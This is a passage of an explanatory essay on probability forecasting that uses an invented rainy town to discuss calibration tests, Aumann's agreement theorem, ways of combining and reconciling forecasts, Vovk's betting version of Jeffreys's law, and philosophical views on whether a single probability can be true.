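1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's plan. The forecaster could then work out the probability of rain each evening and round it to the nearest 10 percent. Rounding would add an error of at most 5 points, and over enough days luck would add no more than another 5. It would therefore rain on between 60 and 80 percent of the days given 70 percent.
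2. For every plan, then, there is a forecasting method that does well against it. The minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928, applies to games in which each player has a finite number of options and may randomise. It implies that a single method must do well against every plan.

Swapping the order like this is usually a mistake. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. Several journals rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and the paper appeared seven years after their first report. Hart's version of the proof shows that *N*³ days are enough to reduce the expected average error to 1/*N*. An error of 10 percentage points therefore takes 1,000 days, the length of the town's record.

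Hart's proof doesn't provide a method, but Foster and Hart describe one simple enough to do by hand. For each number the forecaster might use, the forecaster tracks the *gap*, the number of wet days so far with that forecast minus the number there should have been. Suppose the forecaster has said 30 percent on 100 days, 34 of them wet, and 40 percent on 100 days, 38 of them wet. The gaps are +4 and −2. If some number has a gap of zero, the forecaster says that number. Otherwise the forecaster finds two neighbouring numbers, the lower with a positive gap and the higher with a negative one, and chooses between them at random, with odds that make the gaps cancel on average. Here that means saying 30 percent with probability 1/3 and 40 percent with probability 2/3, because 1/3 × 4 = 2/3 × 2.

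The forecaster wants to keep the sum of the squared gaps small. A forecast of *x* changes this sum by roughly twice the gap at *x* times (*y* − *x*), where *y* is again 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. The table gives the gap times (*y* − *x*), so a negative number means the record improves.

| Tomorrow's weather | If the forecaster says 30% | If the forecaster says 40% | Average with the odds above |
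|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | +2.8 | −1.2 | +0.13 |
| Dry | −1.2 | +0.8 | +0.13 |

Rain and dry weather have the same average effect, which is close to zero. The small remainder comes from the gap between 30 and 40 percent, and it shrinks if the forecaster uses a finer scale. Foster and Hart call this approach "backcasting", because the forecaster corrects past errors and doesn't try to predict tomorrow.

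Foster and Hart suggest that this makes the good calibration of some well-known forecasters less mysterious. By June 2019 the website FiveThirtyEight had given a probability of about 10 percent to 107,962 outcomes in politics and sport, and 9 percent of them had happened. Foster and Hart claim only that good calibration is so easy to achieve that it isn't surprising, not that such forecasters consciously balance their errors.

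Stricter versions of the test don't necessarily help. According to Foster and Vohra, a randomising forecaster can even be calibrated on every set of days that a computer program could pick out from past weather and forecasts. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general result about tests that end after a fixed number of days. If anyone who knows the real probabilities passes such a test at least 95 percent of the time, then someone who knows nothing about the weather can also pass it at least 95 percent of the time, whatever happens. A one-day test suggests why. Any forecast might be the truth, and the test must almost never fail a forecaster who knows the truth, so it can hardly fail anyone.

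Researchers have found ways around this, but most have drawbacks. Some tests fail any forecaster who doesn't know the real probabilities, but may take an enormous number of days to do so. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that a forecaster without this knowledge could pass only by being able to factor large numbers. Many commercial codes have relied on the difficulty of that task. Other tests compare several forecasters with each other.

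In the invented town, someone who follows Foster and Hart's method and never looks at an instrument can pass the ordinary test without knowing any meteorology, but will fail a test that checks the days after a low barometer separately from the days after a high one. The method can't tell the two groups of days apart, so its average forecast will be about the same for both. It rains on 50 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, so the forecaster must fail on at least one of them. To pass this test, a forecaster needs to read the barometer or something that carries the same information.

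The forecaster with the dice also has no skill. In a town where past weather does not help predict tomorrow's, a forecaster without instruments can stay calibrated only by saying close to 30 percent nearly every day, which is no better than the climatological forecast. Foster and Hart conclude that we should test expertise with the Brier score and not with calibration alone, because anyone can bring the calibration score close to zero.

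Foster and Hart still think calibration is worth having, because people can take calibrated numbers at face value. They describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was badly calibrated. The people who ordered stock had learned to buy more than it suggested. When a more accurate and well calibrated model replaced it, they kept ordering more than the model suggested, and the company lost money until they noticed.

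Forecasters who have real knowledge can become calibrated without discarding it. They can replace each number they intend to give with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when they intended to give that number. Foster and Hart prove that, in the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the forecaster's calibration score, whatever the weather does. The newcomer who misreads the barometer could correct the forecasts this way without discovering the mistake. Dawid called a very similar correction incoherent in 1982, when he had no guarantee that it would help.

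## Can two forecasters both stay correct once their forecasts are compared?

On an evening with a low barometer and a west wind, the town's barometer forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of rain and the wind forecaster gives 48 percent. Each forecast is correct given what that forecaster knows. Suppose they now share their numbers, and both have studied the town's full table of 1,000 days. Each can work out what the other observed, because the barometer forecaster says 50 percent only after a low reading and the wind forecaster says 48 percent only after a west wind. It rained on 200 of the 250 days that followed evenings with both a low barometer and a west wind, so both change their forecast to 80 percent.

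They could do this without the table if they had kept a joint record of how often it rained after one said 50 and the other said 48.

Both forecasters were right to give their first numbers, given what they knew, but each must revise after hearing the other's. If the barometer forecaster hears "48" and still says 50, he is ignoring information he has, like the person who reads the barometer and says 30 every evening.

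The two forecasters nearly agreed before they met, but both moved by at least 30 points because each had a different reason to go above the town's average of 30 percent. When the barometer is low and the wind is from the east, they start much further apart, at 50 and 12 percent, and settle on 20.

### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a general result about such meetings under two assumptions. The first is a *common prior*, meaning that both people had the same probabilities for everything before either received any private information. The town's table serves as the common prior for the two forecasters. The second is that their present probabilities are *common knowledge*, meaning that both people know the two numbers, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can usually make their numbers common knowledge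 by saying them aloud face to face.

Under these assumptions, the two probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different things.

The proof uses the averaging property of calibrated forecasts. Suppose it is common knowledge that the barometer forecaster says *p* and the wind forecaster says *q*. The barometer forecaster can group all the evenings consistent with their common knowledge by barometer reading, and must say *p* in every group, because otherwise *p* would not be common knowledge. Since the forecasts are calibrated, the frequency of rain in each group is *p*, so the average over all these evenings is also *p*. Grouping the same evenings by wind direction shows that the overall frequency is *q*, so *p* = *q*.

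Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" once one has the right framework. But when the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis came across it as students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe it, as the two recall in *Rational Dialogues* (2023).

Knowing each other's numbers isn't enough to make two forecasters agree. The following example has the same structure as one of Aumann's. In another town, sunsets are red, orange, yellow or grey, all equally often. Rain always follows a red or grey sunset and never follows an orange or yellow one. Clara can tell only whether a sunset is in the red-or-orange group or the yellow-or-grey group. Omar can tell only whether it is grey. After a red sunset, Clara's forecast is 50 percent and Omar's is 33 percent. Clara can work out Omar's forecast because she knows the sunset wasn't grey, and Omar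 can work out Clara's because it is 50 percent whatever she sees.

The numbers aren't common knowledge, because Omar can't rule out a yellow sunset, in which case Clara wouldn't know whether his number was 33 or 100. When Omar says "33 percent" aloud, Clara repeats her 50 because she already knew his number. If the sunset had been yellow, his announcement would have ruled out grey for her, and she would have dropped to 0. Omar therefore learns from her repeated 50 that the sunset was red or orange, and he moves to 50 as well, even though he already knew that her original forecast was 50.

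### Reaching agreement by exchanging numbers

Aumann's proof assumes that people's probabilities are already common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how they can become common knowledge. Two people with a common prior take turns stating their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. If each could have made only a finite number of different observations, they reach the same probability after a finite number of turns. In the town, this takes three turns. The barometer forecaster says 50 percent, the wind forecaster says 80 percent, and the barometer forecaster then revises to 80 percent.

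The exchange can also reveal much more complicated information. In *A Note on Prediction Markets*, Dawid and Mortera (2017) gave an example using data on 82 cars from the 1993 model year. One imaginary expert knows eleven features of a car, and another knows nine different ones. Both know how all the features are related to price in the data. For one car, their separate estimates are about $40,600 and $30,600. After hearing the first expert's estimate, the second expert moves to $38,300. By the tenth round both are at about $39,700, the same estimate that someone who knew all twenty features would give, although neither has mentioned any of the car's features. Each estimate reveals one more combination of the features that the speaker knows, and after nine estimates the second expert has in effect revealed all nine.

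Forecasters can agree without using all the information they have between them. Dawid and Mortera describe two experts who each see the result of a different fair coin toss and must give the probability that the two results match. Each says 50 percent, whatever they have seen. Neither learns anything from the other's forecast, so both can repeat 50 percent forever, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare. If the starting probabilities have no special symmetry, different observations lead to different forecasts, so one exchange is enough to reveal everything relevant.

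It is hard to judge a real conversation by these results. In 1982 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed how to construct a case where two reasonable people repeat the same conflicting numbers as many times as you like and then suddenly agree. Four decades later Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that almost any finite series of numbers could be the start of a reasonable conversation. In one of their examples, two people take turns saying 25 percent, four times in all, and then both say 75. The only exception is that if one person says 0 or 100 percent, the other must agree immediately. Someone who reads a transcript of two forecasters repeatedly saying 70 and 90 percent can therefore conclude only that they haven't finished, not that either is being unreasonable.

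Real forecasters also seldom know enough about each other to work out what evidence lies behind a forecast. Aumann imagines two people who toss the same coin in private and use the formula that Ana uses for rain. One gives heads a probability of 2/3 and the other gives it 1/3. If each has tossed once, the results were one head and one tail, and both should move to 1/2. But someone who tossed four times and got three heads would also say 2/3. If neither knows how often the other tossed, both may be inclined to give more weight to their own results. They can still reach agreement by continuing to exchange probabilities, provided they started with the same opinions about how many tosses each was likely to get. Few people have any opinion about how much evidence a colleague is likely to have, let alone the same opinion as that colleague.

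### What remains when starting opinions differ

Ana and Ben began with different opinions about how likely rain is after a low barometer and a west wind. After ten such days, eight of them wet, Ana puts the probability of rain at 75 percent and Ben puts it at 47 percent. They have watched the same days, and each knows how the other reasons, so they learn nothing from comparing forecasts and neither has a reason to change theirs. Their probabilities can be common knowledge and still differ because they did not start with a common prior.

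De Finetti and Jaynes disagreed about whether this can happen between reasonable people. The economist John Harsanyi argued, like Jaynes, that only a difference in information can justify a difference in probabilities. Aumann saw that his theorem might count against Harsanyi, because people who respect each other's opinions do go on disagreeing about probabilities. But he did not think this settled the matter, since such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning, of the kind that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman were then documenting. If honest people know each other's probabilities and still disagree, one of the theorem's assumptions has failed, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

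People with different priors can still learn from each other. Suppose Ben watched the ten days alone, and Ana, who hasn't seen any of them, is still at 50 percent. She knows that he began as though he had seen 6 wet days out of 20. When he says 47 percent, she can work out that he saw 8 wet days out of 10, since (6 + 8)/(20 + 10) is about 0.47. She adds those ten days to her own two imaginary ones, one wet and one dry, and arrives at 75 percent. Ben's forecast was lower than hers, but she raised hers by 25 points because she used his evidence without adopting his prior.

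Aumann concluded that when experts try to agree on one probability, comparing and revising their numbers makes sense if they are indirectly exchanging information. It makes much less sense if they differ only in their prior probabilities.

### Adopting an expert's number

Most people who hear a forecast don't decode it. They just adopt it. The philosopher Haim Gaifman studied in 1988 when this is right, and Dawid applies the idea to risks for individual people. In this theory, an *expert* for you is someone who started with the same probabilities as you and has seen everything you have seen, and possibly more. If you learn the expert's probability for an event and nothing else, you should make it your own:

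P(rain | the expert says *x*) = *x*.

Several different observations could have led the expert to forecast *x*. If you knew which one the expert had made, you would have the same starting point and the same information as the expert, so you would forecast *x* too. Since this is true for each of them, you can forecast *x* without knowing which one it was.

If the forecasters share the table as their prior, the two-instrument forecaster is an expert for the other three. The barometer forecaster is an expert for the climatological forecaster but not for the wind forecaster, who has information the barometer forecaster lacks, so the wind forecaster was right not to copy the 50 percent forecast. If the forecaster who says 90 percent knows everything that the one who says 70 percent knows, only the one who says 70 needs to change their forecast when they compare numbers.

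Dawid points out that this kind of expertise is relative to a person. Ben has seen ten days that Ana hasn't, but he isn't an expert for her, because he started from a different opinion. Lewis's Principal Principle amounts to treating physical chance as an expert for everybody.

A resident who knows the table but has no instruments should say 50 percent after hearing only the barometer forecaster, and 48 after hearing only the wind forecaster. Combining the two forecasts is harder. Dawid notes that the right combination depends on how much information the experts share, and that it may differ from the experts' number even when they all agree. If two people read the same barometer and both say 50 percent, the second adds nothing, and the resident should say 50. If one of them had reached 50 from a different instrument, the resident should probably go higher.

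One common rule treats the forecasts as separate pieces of evidence and multiplies their effects on the odds of rain. The town's overall odds are 3 to 7. A low barometer raises them to 1 to 1, which multiplies them by 7/3. A west wind raises them from 3 to 7 to 12 to 13, which multiplies them by 28/13. Applying both gives

3/7 × 7/3 × 28/13 = 28/13,

or a probability of 68 percent. That is closer to 80 than either forecast was, but still 12 points too low. The rule assumes that the two instruments are unrelated to each other on wet days taken alone and on dry days taken alone. If so, about 93 of the 700 dry days would have followed a low barometer and a west wind, but only 50 did.

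No formula using only the numbers 30, 50 and 48 can be right everywhere, because another town could have the same numbers and a different table. Even if the four combinations of barometer and wind were again equally common, the frequency of rain after a low barometer and a west wind could be anything from 76 to 96 percent.

The resident's task is easy if the forecasters speak in turn and each hears the earlier forecasts. Dawid and Mortera prove that a listener with the same prior as the forecasters and no private information should then adopt the latest forecast and ignore the others. If the barometer forecaster says 50 percent and the wind forecaster then says 80 percent, the resident should also say 80 percent. The same reasoning supports treating the price in a *prediction market*, where people trade contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, as a probability.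 A price of 0.58 would then mean a 58 percent chance of the event. This assumes that all the traders share a prior, which is a strong assumption about people who are betting against each other.

### Splitting the difference

Someone who hears forecasts of 50 and 48 and knows nothing else about the forecasters will probably average the two numbers. The average is badly calibrated, even though both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

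| Barometer and wind | Barometer forecast | Wind forecast | Average | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, west | 50% | 48% | 49% | 80% |
| Low, east | 50% | 12% | 31% | 20% |
| High, west | 10% | 48% | 29% | 16% |
| High, east | 10% | 12% | 11% | 4% |

The statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that if two calibrated forecasters ever give different numbers, any weighted average of their forecasts that gives some weight to each is uncalibrated.

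A short calculation shows why for equal weights. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the two forecasts for a day, let *z* be their average, and let *y* again be 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. On the days when a calibrated forecaster says *x*, the average of *y* is *x*, so over the whole record the average of *xy* equals the average of *x*². If *z* were calibrated, the average of *zy* would likewise equal the average of *z*². But since both forecasters are calibrated, the average of *zy* equals the average of (*x*₁² + *x*₂²)/2, and

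*z*² = (*x*₁² + *x*₂²)/2 − (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²/4.

The two sides therefore differ by a quarter of the average squared gap between the two forecasts. This difference is zero only if the forecasters always agree, and in the town it is 0.0181.

Averaging still improves the Brier score. The barometer forecaster scores 0.17 and the wind forecaster 0.1776. The averaged forecasts score 0.1557, which is the mean of those two scores minus the same 0.0181. Someone who can't learn anything about the forecasters' methods is therefore better off using the average than picking one of the two at random. In this town the average also beats the better forecaster, though that isn't guaranteed.

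A listener who records how often it rains at each average can do much better. It rains on 80 percent of the days when the average is 49, so the listener can replace 49 with 80 and correct the other three averages in the same way. The score then falls to 0.1232, the same as the two-instrument forecaster's. Ranjan and Gneiting recommend this kind of correction after averaging, and tested theirs by combining National Weather Service rain forecasts with statistical ones.

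### A gambler who hears both

A third person who hears both forecasts can use the difference between them, even if the forecasters never meet, or meet and refuse to change their numbers. *Jeffreys's law*, named after the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, holds that two successful forecasters must end up giving nearly the same forecasts. In *Logic of subjective probability*, Vovk (2023) proves a version of the law about bets.

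A gambler starts with $1 to bet against each forecaster, at that forecaster's own odds and without going into debt. The more money the gambler makes from a forecaster, the stronger the evidence against the forecasts. If a forecaster's probabilities are correct, the gambler has at most a 1 percent chance of ever turning the $1 into $100. Vovk borrows a scale from Jeffreys on which turning $1 into more than $100 counts as decisive evidence against the forecasts.

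Suppose the forecasters say *p* and *q* on some day. Their similarity is measured by

H = √(*pq*) + √((1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)),

which equals 1 if *p* and *q* are the same and gets smaller as they move apart. Vovk shows that the gambler can bet so that, after *n* days, the capitals K₁ and K₂ won from the two forecasters satisfy

√(K₁K₂) = 1/(H₁ × H₂ × … × Hₙ).

The left side is the geometric mean of the two capitals. It never falls, and it grows on every day when the forecasts differ.

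To do this, the gambler gives rain the probability *g* = √(*pq*)/H, which lies between the two forecasts. The gambler then bets against each forecaster, and each bet multiplies the capital by the gambler's probability for what happens divided by the forecaster's. The bet against the first forecaster multiplies it by *g*/*p* if it rains and by (1 − *g*)/(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. This bet is fair at the forecaster's own odds because *p* × *g*/*p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *g*)/(1 − *p*) = 1.

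After a low reading, the climatological forecaster says 30 percent and the barometer forecaster says 50 percent. H is 0.979, and the gambler's forecast is 39.6 percent.

| Next day | Capital against the climatological forecaster | Capital against the barometer forecaster | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | × 1.319 | × 0.791 | × 1.022 |
| Dry | × 0.863 | × 1.209 | × 1.022 |

The gambler wins from one forecaster and loses to the other, but after a low reading the geometric mean of the two capitals grows by 2.2 percent whatever the weather. After a high reading, when the forecasts are 30 and 10 percent, it grows by 3.4 percent. If low and high readings are equally common, the mean passes $100 after about 168 days. At least one of the two capitals is then above $100, so the gambler has discredited at least one forecaster. It also takes about 168 days with the original two forecasters,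 if one says 70 percent every day and the other says 90 and 50 percent equally often. If calibration were the only test, both could go on making these forecasts indefinitely.

We can tell which forecaster loses from the town's table, though not from the law alone. If the weather follows the usual frequencies, after 168 days the gambler will have about half a million dollars from betting against the climatological forecaster and about two cents left of the dollar staked against the barometer forecaster.

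The climatological forecasts are still valid relative to the climatological forecaster's information, because the gambler's bets depend on the barometer. The gambler learns the reading from the barometer forecaster's number, then bets on rain if it is low and against rain if it is high. The 1 percent limit on the gambler's chances assumes that the forecaster has taken account of everything the gambler uses, so the climatological forecaster would be foolish to offer bets to anyone who has a barometer.

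The gambler does even better against the barometer and wind forecasters, and typically passes $100 against the wind forecaster after about 77 days and against the barometer forecaster after about 117. Both are discredited, although each reads their own instrument perfectly, because each one's forecasts reveal something the other needed to know.

Vovk takes Jeffreys's law to support the idea of objective probabilities, since forecasters who survive such bets can't keep giving very different numbers. In the town, a forecaster who reads both instruments survives a gambler who knows only those two readings. But if the gambler learned more about the rain from a new instrument, the two-instrument forecaster would be in the same position as the climatological forecaster.

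### Reconciling two models of the same data

The gambler reveals a flaw in a set of forecasts but doesn't repair it. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) describe a procedure that does in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. They consider statistical models that are about equally accurate overall but give very different probabilities for the same person, such as a prisoner applying for parole. If one model puts the risk of a violent crime at 10 percent and another puts it at 50, a decision based on either is hard to justify.

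Unlike Aumann's two people, who share a prior but have different evidence, the two people here share the evidence but have different models, and neither needs a prior. Before the procedure starts, they choose how large a difference between their forecasts counts as a disagreement, and in what share of cases they will tolerate one.

1. Find all the cases on which the models disagree. Separate those where the first model gives the higher number from those where the second does.
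2. In each of these two sets, compare each model's average forecast with the actual frequency. The two averages differ, so at least one of them must be wrong.
3. Pick the worst error, counting both its size and the share of cases it affects. Correct that model by adding or subtracting the same amount on every case in the set, so that its average matches the frequency.
4. Repeat until the models disagree on fewer cases than the chosen share.

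Each correction lowers the corrected model's Brier score by the share of cases in the set times the square of the error. A score can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

Suppose the town's barometer and wind forecasters give all their records to a clerk, who follows this procedure and counts any difference of more than 5 points as a disagreement. At first the two forecasters disagree only when the barometer is low and the wind is from the east, or when the barometer is high and the wind is from the west.

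| Correction | Evenings | Forecaster corrected | Change in forecast | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High, west | Wind | 48% to 16% | 0.1776 to 0.1520 |
| 2 | Low, east | Barometer | 50% to 20% | 0.1700 to 0.1475 |
| 3 | Low, east | Wind | 12% to 20% | 0.1520 to 0.1504 |
| 4 | High, west | Barometer | 10% to 16% | 0.1475 to 0.1466 |

Both sets of forecasts have improved, and they never differ by more than 2 points, so the clerk stops. But on evenings with a low barometer and a west wind, the forecasters still give 50 and 48 percent chances of rain, and it rains after 80 percent of those evenings. The clerk never checked them because the two forecasts were so close.

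Roth and colleagues say explicitly that their procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. They mention another procedure, Merge, that would do better here. It groups cases by the pair of forecasts they received and replaces both forecasts with the frequency of the event in that group. In the town, this changes 50 and 48 to 80 in one step. Merge needs more data than the first procedure if the two people want very close agreement, but less if they want only a few cases left in dispute.

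Even perfect agreement between the two forecasters wouldn't show that theirs were the only possible probabilities. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50 percent chance of rain with one in which God chose half of the days at random, before time began, and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. No one could tell the two worlds apart from weather records. But if a third forecaster predicted new days more accurately, anyone who had said 50 percent would have to admit that the forecast could be improved.

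To guarantee its results for new cases, the procedure also requires a lot of data that nobody used to build either model. If the two people will tolerate forecasts that differ by more than ε in a share α of cases, the number of cases they need grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²). Roth and colleagues call this remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. But with α and ε both set at 5 percent, it comes to about 3 million cases, before allowing for constants and logarithms. An insurer might have that many customers, but a town with one rain gauge and one reading a day would need almost 9,000 years to collect that much data.

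Whatever limits are chosen, the models will still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, one of the 1 percent of people about whom two reconciled models still differ. It doesn't help him that the models agree about nearly everyone else. Roth and colleagues suggest that, because there are so few people like Kasey, an institution could send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast favours the person.

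Models that nearly agree can still lead to different actions. If a $49 cover prevents a $100 loss, a trader in the town would buy it at a 50 percent chance of rain but not at 48 percent. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) extends the procedure so that the corrected models approximately agree on both the probabilities and the best action, even when several people with different costs rely on them.

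*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, a follow-up from January 2025, describes individual probabilities as unknowable but falsifiable. For example, the clerk's first correction falsified the wind forecaster's 48 percent only for evenings when the barometer was known to be high.

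## Can a single probability be called true?

On an evening with a low barometer and a west wind, the town's four forecasters put the chance of rain tomorrow at 30, 50, 48 and 80 percent. All four are well calibrated, but calibration describes their records rather than tomorrow's forecast. The statement "it will rain tomorrow" is true if it rains and false if it doesn't, but it is less clear what would make "80 percent" true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* introduces theories of probability as attempts, at a first pass, to explain what makes statements like "There's a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" true or false, though some philosophers think nothing does.

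### Forecasts as expressions of an attitude

De Finetti wrote that reasoning about probability "merely stems from our being uncertain about something." The blog post *Probability does not exist part iii* reprints the passage and notes that the English economist Stanley Jevons had written in 1874 that "Probability belongs wholly to the mind." If they are right, each of the four forecasts expresses how strongly one person expects rain, and none of them is true or false.

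Expressing an expectation is different from reporting one. Bas van Fraassen (1983), in *Calibration: A Frequency Justification for Personal Probability*, explains the difference with a promise. Suppose someone promises you a horse and never delivers it. When you complain, they answer that they broke no promise, because they were lying when they said "I promise". The excuse is absurd because saying "I promise" makes a promise and doesn't just report one. Similarly, the barometer forecaster who says "50 percent" is expressing his expectation of rain, not just reporting that he has it. He does expect rain to that degree, but a listener who replied "yes, you do" would be treating the forecast as only a report about his mind.

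An attitude can still be good or bad. Van Fraassen asks whether it was reasonable when formed, and whether later events vindicated it. If you decide to see a play, the reviews you have read help make the decision reasonable, and the performance helps vindicate it. By the first standard, 30 percent is a reasonable forecast for someone with no instruments.

Jeffrey (2004), in *Subjective Probability*, uses a puzzle to show that frequencies can't replace judgment altogether. About 49 percent of recorded births have been girls. Call a child a "goy" if it is a girl born before the 22nd century begins or a boy born after. So far the goys are exactly the girls, so 49 percent of recorded births have also been goys. Taking probabilities straight from the records would give the first child of the 22nd century a 49 percent chance of being a girl and a 49 percent chance of being a goy. But that child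 will be a goy only if it is a boy, so the two figures should add up to 100 percent, not 98. Everyone knows to ignore the statistics about goys, but Jeffrey points out that this is a judgment, even if we would all make the same one. The town's 80 percent also depends on the judgment that the barometer and the wind are the right things to sort days by.

This view has the most trouble explaining how people use probabilities inside longer thoughts. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, gives the example of Amy, who is waiting for a package. She thinks the package is 50 percent likely to have arrived if it is at least twice as likely that her mailman is back from vacation as that the post office lost it. An ordinary belief can have content this complicated, but a simple strength of expectation can't, so we would need to invent a new attitude for every such sentence.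 A follower of de Finetti could reply that the sentence describes a pattern in Amy's expectations as a whole. Lennertz finds this more promising but isn't sure it works for people whose expectations break the rules of probability. Even if the reply fails, the objection shows only that we talk about probabilities as though they could be true, not what would make them true.

### Matching the physical chance

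Alan Hájek suggested in 2011 that matching the objective chance is to a degree of belief what truth is to an ordinary belief. Schimmelpfennig (2023), in *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*, explains the appeal of this idea. Two people can each have a consistent set of beliefs, but if most of one person's beliefs are false, the other is doing better. Similarly, we think some weather forecasters are better than others even if all of them give coherent probabilities.

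By this standard, only the two-instrument forecaster's 80 percent is correct this evening if the town's frequencies are physical chances. If the state of the air already determines tomorrow's weather, all four forecasts are wrong.

Past events are a problem for Hájek's proposal. In Schimmelpfennig's example, Thilo has one of 1,000 tickets in a lottery with a single winner. After the draw, but before hearing the result, he is 99.9 percent confident that he has lost. That seems exactly right, but the chance that he lost is now either 0 or 100 percent. A defender could compare his confidence with the chance just before the draw, but would then need a rule for choosing the time, and that rule would have to take account of what Thilo knows.

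In *What is justified credence?* (2018), Richard Pettigrew asks why a forecast should match the chance rather than something else, such as the share of people who expect rain after seeing the same barometer reading. He replies that a forecast that matches the chance can be expected to come closest to what actually happens. This explains why forecasters should care about chances, but it makes the chance a guide to what happens rather than the standard of correctness itself.

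### What the evidence supports

A probability assigned to a statement might instead be correct because the evidence supports the statement to exactly that degree. Keynes held this view, and Ramsey criticised it. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls this degree of support the statement's *evidential probability*.

Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, give an example that separates evidential probability from both chance and opinion. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether the next toss will use a two-headed or a two-tailed coin. You know this but not how the first toss landed. The chance of heads on the next toss is already 0 or 100 percent, and people may have any degree of confidence in heads. But your evidence supports heads to a degree of exactly 50 percent.

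All four of the town's forecasts can then be true. The probability of rain is 30 percent given only the long-run frequency, and 50 percent given the low barometer reading as well. These statements conflict no more than "the station is two miles from the church" and "the station is three miles from the harbour". Someone who knew the table could still get such a probability wrong, for example by saying "10 percent, given a low barometer".

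This looks easy in the town example because the table gives a frequency for every reading. Lennertz asks what probability our evidence gives to rain in Rome on the first day of the year 0, and it is hard to believe there is an exact answer. Buchanan and Dogramaci allow that the evidence sometimes doesn't fix a precise number, for example for rain in Paris exactly 100 years from now. They need to assume only that it sometimes does and that it never fixes two different numbers.

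Buchanan and Dogramaci go further and identify personal probabilities with beliefs about evidential probability. On their view, to be 80 percent confident of rain is to believe that rain is 80 percent likely. But if one person is 75 percent confident of rain and another is 25 percent confident, and each belief is about that person's own evidence, both beliefs can be true. The two people don't disagree, although they seem to.

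Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that evidence determines whether such beliefs are true, but the beliefs aren't about anyone's evidence. They compare two children in different time zones who both believe that it is noon. The time zones make one child right and the other wrong, though neither has a belief about time zones. Adapting an idea of the philosopher John MacFarlane, Buchanan and Dogramaci say that we should judge everyone's probabilities by our own current evidence. Before the forecasters share their evidence, the barometer forecaster should therefore count the 50 percent forecast as true and the other three as false, while the two-instrument forecaster should count only the 80 percent forecast as true.

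This restores the disagreement. Awkwardly, though, if it rains tomorrow, everyone who sees the rain will have evidence that supports 100 percent and will have to call all four forecasts false. Schimmelpfennig accepts a similar result for the lottery. If we know that Thilo won, we should say that his belief that he probably lost was false, although his evidence didn't mislead him. That distinction seems reasonable, but people who want to praise yesterday's forecast of 80 percent will need a word other than "true".

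Lennertz defends the link between personal probability and evidence against a different objection, which he takes from the philosopher Jason Konek. Suppose Amy knows that her package arrived only if a huge prime number ends in 1 or 3. The number is 2 to the power 82,589,933, minus 1. Primes this large always end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and Amy hasn't worked out the last digit, so she is 50 percent confident that the package arrived. But she also knows that her evidence settles whether it did, because it includes the definition of the number. (The number ends in 1. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6, and dividing 82,589,933 by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, so this power ends in 2.) Amy therefore believes that her evidence supports either 0 or 100 percent, so her confidence can't be a belief that it supports 50.

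Lennertz replies that Amy *accepts* 50 percent without believing it. Accepting something here means taking it for granted for some purpose. People do this when they use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land, even though they think Einstein's theory is closer to the truth. Lennertz also describes a diner who keeps getting either $45 or $55 when she calculates the tip. Short of time, she settles on $50 and asks each of the five people at the table for $10. Lennertz leaves open whether Amy's acceptance counts as a personal probability or only leads her to act as if she had one.

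Either way, Amy's 50 percent is sensible but not true, and she knows it. Buchanan and Dogramaci prefer to count more of a person's situation as evidence. They imagine a meteorologist whose data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but who knows that a drug has disrupted her ability to interpret the data. Her data alone don't support 50 percent, but they may well support it when combined with what she knows about the drug.

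### Closeness to what happens

The American philosopher James Joyce and Pettigrew judge personal probabilities by their *accuracy*, or closeness to the truth. The perfectly accurate probability of rain was 100 percent if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and the closer a forecast was to that figure, the more accurate it was. A probability between 0 and 100 percent is never simply true, but some are more accurate than others.

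The next table measures inaccuracy with the squared penalty used in the Brier score. The last three columns show the penalty a forecaster expects for each number, based on the forecaster's own probability of rain.

| Forecast | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry | Expected by the climatological forecaster | Expected by the barometer forecaster | Expected by the two-instrument forecaster |
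|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 48% | 0.2704 | 0.2304 | 0.2424 | 0.2504 | 0.2624 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

If it rains, the forecaster who used both instruments ranks first and the one who used only climatology, with no instruments, ranks last. The order reverses if the day is dry, which happens after one in five evenings with a low barometer and a west wind.

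It seems wrong to let luck decide who gave the best forecast. Pettigrew describes two people, Aafira and Halim, who are both 90 percent confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira is confident because she remembers that about nine in ten days like this one were followed by a sunny day. Halim is confident only because he likes the sun. They will be equally accurate whatever happens, but only Aafira's confidence is justified.

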